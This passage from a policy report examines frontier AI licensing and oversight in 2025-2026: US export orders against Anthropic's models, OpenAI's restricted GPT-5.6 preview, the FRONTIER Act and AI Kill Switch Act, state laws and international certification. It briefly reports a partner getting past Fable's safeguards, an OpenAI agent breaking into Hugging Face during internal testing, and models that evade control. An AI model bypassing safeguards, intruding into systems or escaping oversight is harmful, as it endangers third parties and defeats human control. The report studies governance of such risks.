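| **EU: model above 10^25 operations** | That the model exists and passes the threshold; usually a risk report near release | Nothing | Evaluate, restrict or withdraw the model; fine the provider |

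China's regulator examines a service most closely before launch, but mainly checks the content it produces for the public. The EU asks about risks closer to those in the frontier licensing proposals, such as biological weapons and loss of control, but cannot make a developer wait for its approval. Developers don't need approval from either to train a model or use it purely internally, the stages at which Anderljung and colleagues feared models could be stolen.

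Even the EU's binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer. None of the other 19 had such a duty, and almost all the public bodies that evaluate AI lacked the power to act on their findings.

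## Case-by-case release approval in the United States, 2025 to 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use the newest models of two American AI companies. Anthropic switched its models off because of an export order, and OpenAI limited a launch at officials' request. Congress had passed no law requiring a licence to release a model, and an order President Trump signed on 2 June disclaimed any such requirement.

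### The weights rule of January 2025

The government had earlier planned a much narrower control. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited exports of AI chips and added the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the list of technologies that need an export licence. Foreign customers could still have used such a model through a website, because the weights would have stayed in the United States.

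The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The department said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The list therefore had no entry for model weights when officials wanted to control a model a year later, so they had to use another instrument.

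### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In May the White House nearly issued an order in response but pulled it over fears that it would block innovation, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers. The final version cut the proposed government review from 90 days to 30. For a model that earns money for 18 months, the review would take up 5.5 per cent of that period instead of about 16 per cent.

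Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get early access. They can also work with officials to choose these partners. The general public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

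Section 3(c) says that the review provisions do not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to those provisions, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have. A company could not sue to enforce section 3(c), because the order creates no enforceable rights.

### The export order against Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's two most powerful models. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had less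 than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo, and switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick did not explain the danger, so the public heard about it from the two sides of the dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, presented the government's case, which law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In this account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and this bypass could make a cyberweapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

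Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. It said it had confirmed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Both sides therefore accept that someone got past a safeguard, but they disagree about what that person could then do. Outsiders cannot judge this without the technical evidence, which Commerce did not publish with the order.

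On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They wanted to know what criteria he would use to lift the restriction, how long that would take and who would decide, and they requested answers by 26 June.

That day, Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5. Slaughter and May put the list at more than 100 American organisations and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate.

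On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day. Slaughter and May reports that limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. These limits presumably rested on Anthropic's own commitments, since *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes Lutnick as lifting the requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models".

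### How an export rule took models off the American market

If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer who works there, US export law treats this as an export to France, known as a *deemed export*. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose, so Anthropic would have needed to know its users' immigration status as well as their nationality. It could not reliably check even their nationality, so the only way to exclude every foreign national was to exclude all users.

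Commerce usually adds a technology to its list by writing a rule. An "is informed" letter is much faster because it immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Commerce sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales to China and Russia. Just Security calls the Anthropic order unprecedented in its breadth because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

The legal basis for this is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners. The larger problem is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. An employee who handles the weights probably receives the technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. Commerce has also treated cloud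 computing as a service outside these controls.

Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed export rules already exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with much effort.

Rozenshtein suggests the government could better argue that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick restricted both models as a whole, including their help with essays and spreadsheets. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it.

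The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the requirement a week later, so a court is less likely to decide the question in that case.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

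OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the participants' identities with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which officials approved customers case by case. This would have given the government much more control, because it could reject customers rather than only learn who they were.

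OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, and that it had agreed to this one because it seemed the best route to a broad release within weeks. By 8 July the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with the company's executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

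### The unpublished framework and the September accord

Officials had 60 days from 2 June to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline but would not disclose the resulting framework. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

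Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a secure environment, limit employees' access to it and log who uses it. Various officials conduct the review, rather than a single agency. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the tests more informative but leaves little time to fix any problems found.

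The framework excludes open models. If the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, open models need approval more than closed ones, because developers cannot recall them after release, whereas Anthropic was able to switch off its closed models within hours. China's draft export rules have a similar gap. The US exemption may reflect legal caution as well as policy, since US export controls generally do not apply to software that anyone may freely copy.

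Fortune (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that they could not see the rules. Without knowing the threshold, they could not plan around it, whereas the largest companies had commented on a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of groups from the left and right that asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

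On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a separate voluntary accord on how the companies should police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable they agreed on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum internal controls, and an independent committee of its board will aim to review its compliance. None of these steps gives officials a say over a particular release, but the auditors' reports could later support a licence application if a law required a licence.

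Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Congress may therefore see the framework before the public does.

### What other powers the government has

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law and AI, examines which existing laws could restrict AI development without a new statute. The main ones are:

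| Law | What the government could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Export control law** | Require a licence, by letter if necessary, before foreigners receive a model | Remote use may not be an export; published weights generally fall outside |
| **Defense Production Act** | Demand information about models and tests; in theory, reserve chips for developers that meet safety conditions | No president has used the power over supplies in this way; Congress has to renew the Act periodically |
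| **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** | After declaring an emergency, block dealings with foreigners or make them depend on safety tests | Exempts "informational materials", which might include weights or answers |
| **Communications Act, section 606(c)** | In a war or emergency, close or seize certain electronic devices, perhaps including data centres | Courts might not accept that it covers AI systems |
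| **Federal contracts** | Buy only from developers that submit their models for review | A developer can give up government business |
| **Federal Trade Commission Act** | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and settle on terms such as audits or deletion of a model | Works one case at a time |

LawAI concludes that these laws could not support a complete licensing system. Export law and emergency powers depend on a foreign connection, so they are poorly suited to a case where an American uses an American model to attack an American hospital. Together, though, the laws give officials many ways to pressure companies, because most frontier developers have foreign customers and staff, and many want federal contracts.

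The Defense Production Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval, and protects them from antitrust suits for carrying out those agreements. LawAI thought developers could use such agreements to set common safety standards, or even a pace for larger training runs, creating a voluntary substitute for licensing.

### Whether this is de facto licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote the October article, had already made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because the administration now decides the standards, the early users and the release date. The export order also showed other companies what might happen if they refused a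 request. He worries most about favouritism. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or delay a company that competes with his family's investments.

The administration describes the review as voluntary. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America's lead in AI. The White House denied on social media that it was conducting AI model oversight, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Sacks described the export order as a reluctant last resort against one company that would not fix a dangerous product.

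Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* includes the view that officials who fear a leak of dangerous capability should stop it first and settle the technical argument later. That is a reasonable case for acting fast, and aviation authorities did much the same with the 737 MAX. But they grounded every aircraft of that type and announced why, whereas Lutnick's letter singled out one developer and gave no explanation.

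The two June cases differ. Anthropic faced a licence requirement in the strict sense, because giving foreigners access without permission would have broken the law. The term "de facto" therefore understates the requirement, though it lasted only 18 days and covered only two models.

OpenAI's case fits the term much better. No statute made the company wait, but the government's request changed its plans. Conner quotes Sam Altman as writing that OpenAI had planned an "open access launch" until the government intervened. It is harder to show that OpenAI complied because it feared an export order. The company also wanted a phased release because it was uncertain about the model's hacking abilities, and it hoped to influence the framework that officials were writing. Still, the request came about two weeks after Anthropic's order, and OpenAI's executives probably took that into account.

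Two cases in one month, both about hacking, are not enough to show whether the United States has a lasting system of release approval. That depends on what happens to a company that declines review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the review as stopping short of licensing and warns of gaps if major developers refuse to take part. The claim that the review is de facto licensing would be much weaker if a major developer released a covered model without it and suffered no consequences, but hard to dispute if officials responded with another export letter.

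### How the practice compares with a proper licence

AI developers cannot read the NSA's threshold, and only selected companies have seen the framework, whereas applicants for a bank charter or a drug approval can read the rules before they apply. Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and the questions might reveal attacks that the government does not want to disclose. But the White House could keep the test questions secret and still publish the definitions, the procedure and the names of the officials who decide. The FDA can likewise tell companies what evidence it wants without publishing every detail of its reviewers' work.

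The government also gave few reasons. When Lutnick restored Mythos to some users, he wrote that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Other developers could not tell from this which safeguards he would accept.

The strongest argument for case-by-case approval is its speed. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days and Fable's about 19, much less than the two months a filing in Beijing now takes. But neither company had a deadline it could rely on. An ordinary export licence application normally goes to the president if it is not resolved within 90 days, whereas officials could have left the licence requirement itself in force indefinitely. The new framework's 30-day limit is an improvement, although a company still has no remedy if officials ask for more time.

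The evidence on whether the government treated AI companies equally is mixed. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department in court since the department labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But officials restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, so they were not concerned only with Anthropic. Still, OpenAI received a request and time to prepare, while Anthropic received a deadline that evening.

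A company can usually challenge the loss of a licence, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on notice to licensees and court review. Anthropic could still have asked Commerce to reconsider, or argued in court that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. OpenAI would have had even less to challenge, because it had formally agreed to the limits.

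A licence also protects its holder if officials suddenly change their minds. Anthropic had let the US government and others test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, for thousands of hours in total, but this testing gave the company no security once officials changed their view. A case-by-case clearance also would not help a company much in another country. A foreign regulator could not tell which standard the model had met or which risks the Americans had examined, so it would have nothing definite to recognise.

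## Bills to license auditors and suspend dangerous models, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a federal body to license AI developers, but the bill they introduced two years later requires only testing. The most detailed House bill as of July 2026 would license the private organisations that check developers, but would let developers release models without permission. The Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, would make companies get approval first. Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026.

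### Federal testing without a pass mark

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. The department's testers would attack the model's safeguards as skilled criminals might, then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

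The bill's text is weaker than the compulsory pre-market testing described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It forbids a developer to deploy a model unless the developer is taking part in the programme and has supplied what the department requested. It doesn't require the tests to be complete or set a result that a model must achieve. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model the same week. The ban also applies only to access outside the developer's custody, so the company could use the model internally.

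The senators wanted the tests to help Congress decide what to regulate. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. A 2026 Senate draft published by Sen. Blackburn's office uses the same section headings in its part on AI risk, so the proposal may return in a larger bill.

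### Three tiers of developer

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether they were following their own safety plans. The two representatives split the draft up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

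They introduced the safety part on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
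| **Large** | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
| **Very large** | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The revenue tests leave a gap. A start-up that spent $20 billion of investors' money on models for its own use and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would need no framework, audit or IVO, although Anderljung and colleagues considered secret internal use one of the main reasons to regulate development. A subsidiary of a high-revenue company could not avoid the requirements this way, because the bill also counts affiliates' revenue.

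Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, the bill will eventually stop covering models as capable as today's largest, and only Congress could bring them back in.

The bill would require large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts, and pay a fee, before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. This is a registration duty rather than a licence, because officials would have no power to reject a truthful and complete statement. A company that ignored the duty would pay $10,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for most other violations.

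### Licensing the verifier

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue licences, in the strict sense, to the IVOs, which are private examiners. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, how it would prescribe corrections and how it would keep its methods up to date with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

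The IVO must judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

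Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm would be $10 billion, so the model would pass the test. If the true chance were 3 per cent, the expected harm would be $30 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance, so two competent IVOs could disagree about the same model. The test also allows large benefits to customers to justify a large danger to people who never use the model.

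The IVO would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It would examine internal use as well as public release, with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that response was enough. If new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to send a supplementary report within seven days.

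The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan, breached its duties or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception would give IVOs a good reason to record problems in writing.

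### From a finding to a suspension

Suppose Heron, the model from the earlier example, is now in public use and its developer belongs to the top tier. The IVO finds a reliable way past Heron's biology filter and concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours.

The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally has to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The timetable runs from the day the developer receives the first order:

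- **Day 0.** A provisional order takes effect. It can stop Heron altogether or only, for example, its answers to biological questions.
- **Day 10.** This is the last day for the developer to request a hearing.
- **Day 40.** If the developer waited until day 10, the Secretary must now have held the hearing and decided.
- **Day 45.** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, based on a written finding.
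- **Day 130.** A final order issued on day 40 lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 more days, any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

A suspension of 130 days would take up about 24 per cent of the 18 months in which a model might earn money. The developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and disclose the information behind it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also decides the outcome. No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. An order as short as the one against Anthropic in June, which lasted 18 days, could end before any judge had considered the evidence. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district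 court in Washington, DC. The model stays off in the meantime unless the judge decides otherwise. The judge can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A company that defied an order would pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also apply to modified versions of Heron and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not use distillation to evade it. It would not apply to someone who had already downloaded published weights, unless that person was acting with the developer.

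The meaning of "imminent" determines how often the Secretary could use this power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the risk has to be present but the harm may be years away, so a model with a serious and foreseeable danger would qualify on its first day. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning, that disaster is close, in which case the Secretary could do little about a model that was unsafe but not about to cause a disaster.

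The bill also makes these orders the only way for the president or any official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent another letter like the June export letter on those grounds, though officials could still try to justify one by citing a different danger, such as ordinary espionage.

### A judge or a kill switch

Under the draft that Anthropic circulated in October, officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to CNA, the draft has the same thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The outside evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

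A judge would help protect against the favouritism that worries Conner, and judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But few judges could quickly assess a dispute about a biology filter, and someone would have to bear the risk in the meantime. Anthropic would be subject to this law and had recently lost two models because of an official's letter, so it has an obvious interest in making suspension harder. Its experience is also a fair argument for independent review.

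The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security a broader power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report certain incidents to the department within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security could order a company to slow a system down or switch it off. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

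The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and, where the operator offers it to others, the system earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Heron's training cost about $167 million, but Heron would have no earnings from the previous year at launch. If officials counted each model separately, the power would not apply at launch, when people would know least about the model.

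The bill might also not have covered the incident that prompted it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and the agent used a model that OpenAI had not released.

| Proposal | Who examines the developer or its models | Who can stop a model | On what ground |
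|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill** | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Failure to take part or supply materials |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Licensed IVO, for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk from one of three listed causes |
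| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Nobody from outside; the operator reports incidents | Department of Homeland Security | An incident the bill covers |

### State laws and the dispute over pre-emption

States have acted faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report serious incidents, but it does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds registration, which requires large developers to file a statement about themselves and their owners. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit. None of the three requires developers to wait for approval.

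California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct.

The FRONTIER Act would override much of this. No state could adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new. The bill would also bar states from requiring developers to get certification or "other approval" against catastrophic risk before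 releasing a model, so a state could not set up its own frontier licence, even though the federal bill doesn't contain one. The ban on state rules has no end date, whereas the one in the June draft would have expired after three years.

The bill leaves states free to protect children, apply general laws and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue for penalties.

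The case for one national rule is strongest for catastrophic risk, because a pathogen would spread across state borders. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad pre-emption, accepts that the federal government should handle such risks. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most. That argument is weak here, because the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier begins at 10^26 operations, a threshold small businesses are unlikely to reach.

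On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. A state licence would presumably survive it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan also wants disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

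The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so a member will have to reintroduce it. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the committee (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they will need Republican support before a bill can reach the president, who would then decide whether to sign it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

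### Would licensed auditors work?

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the registry proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory behind these bills in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments are too slow and know too little to write detailed rules for AI, but that companies should not regulate themselves either. They propose that the government decide what outcome it wants and make companies buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

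Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting a public standard without prescribing a test. This is an advantage over schemes that license developers directly, because an IVO could adopt a new method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities within weeks, whereas a federal rule might take most of a year.

The theory works best where failures are frequent enough to count. A regulator of self-driving cars could compare accident rates, but catastrophes from AI should be very rare. Suppose that a careless IVO leaves each of its three clients with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that nothing happens in five years is 0.95^15, or 46 per cent. The government would often have no outcome to help it distinguish this IVO from a careful one, and when it did get one, the harm would already have happened. It would have to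 judge the IVO's methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the market was meant to provide.

#### Who chooses and pays

The developer would choose its IVO and, unless the regulations provided otherwise, pay for it. The developer could therefore look for a lenient one, as shipowners could with classification societies. The bill prohibits developers from making payment for the yearly compliance audit depend on the result, but it has no such ban on payments to the IVO, whose work matters more. The Under Secretary would have to add one through the rules on conflicts of interest.

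The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. In the experiment (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*), some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment shows that a system in which companies hire their own auditors can fail badly and that fairly simple changes can improve it. Because it changed several things at once, it does not show how much the source of the money mattered.

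The FRONTIER Act includes one of these changes by allowing the Under Secretary to order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings. Congress could add the other two by letting officials assign the IVO and pay it from fees on developers. But a model's danger is much harder to measure than smoke, so repeating the assessment would expose fewer false reports.

#### Competence and immunity

Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and many of the people with the skills to do it work for the developers. A strict independence rule would exclude some of them. The bill partly allows for this shortage. The duty to retain an IVO would start only when the government had licensed one with room for a client, and developers would then have up to a year to comply. If no organisation qualified, the largest developers would have no IVO. A small market would also make licences hard to revoke. After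 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms could audit the largest companies, which made it riskier to punish any of the four.

The bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Injured people and bereaved families could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules would be protected from liability, and nobody could sue an IVO for damaged property. Without some protection, insurers might refuse to cover IVOs at all, since a single claim could exceed $1 billion. But this immunity extends to gross carelessness, which is hard to reconcile with Fathom's claim that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. Congress could instead cap the damages or require insurance up to a fixed amount, so that a careless IVO would risk losing money as well as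 its licence.

#### No veto before release

An IVO could not stop a release, and a developer would not have to consult one first. The developer would publish its own risk report by launch day. With assessments six months apart, a model could be on the market for six months before an IVO reported on it, which is a third of the sales life of a model that earned money for 18 months. Ongoing access might reveal a problem sooner. The Secretary could block a launch in advance, but only if the evidence of imminent risk was strong enough.

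The bill is also weak on dangers short of an emergency. A developer would have to respond to the IVO's recommendations, and could pay up to $1 million a day for not responding, but no clause clearly requires it to carry them out. The Under Secretary's regulations might add that requirement. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix safety problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

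These weaknesses may be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, since a suspension order can still take effect within hours. But nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights. The bill treats publication as a change that calls for a new risk assessment, but the developer makes that assessment itself and then decides whether to publish. Congress could fix this by requiring very large developers to obtain a favourable opinion from an IVO before publishing weights. That requirement would in effect be a licence, but it would cover only the decision to publish.

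## Plans to recognise AI licences and certificates across borders, 2023 to 2026

As of early December 2026, no two countries appear to have agreed to recognise each other's licences to develop frontier AI models. Hardly any such licences exist. The EU and the US states let developers train and release models without permission, and China's filing system covers public services rather than development. The closest provision is Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, which could let foreign bodies assess AI systems against European rules. But it does not apply to frontier models, and it requires agreements that the EU does not seem to have made for AI yet.

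### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify states and leave each state's regulator to oversee companies. A state would earn its certificate by writing common minimum standards into its law and showing that its regulator could enforce them. The plan excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence use.

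It follows the model of ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation; the International Maritime Organization, its equivalent for shipping; and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. These bodies have little power to punish anyone, but states act on their findings. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls below ICAO's standards.

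The IAIO's standards could require each state to issue three kinds of licence:

- **For a model**, if its training takes more than about 10^24 operations. The developer would describe the training procedure, data and hardware in advance, and the developer or an outside body would evaluate the risks.
- **For a company** that trains large models. It would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
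- **For a data centre** with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The operator would have to turn away unlicensed companies and projects, account for every chip it bought and report customers who were training frontier models.

The suggested thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would take 29 days to perform 10^24 operations. A developer could avoid the data-centre licence by using 500 chips for two months, but would still need the model licence. According to the paper, states would adjust the model threshold as training became more efficient.

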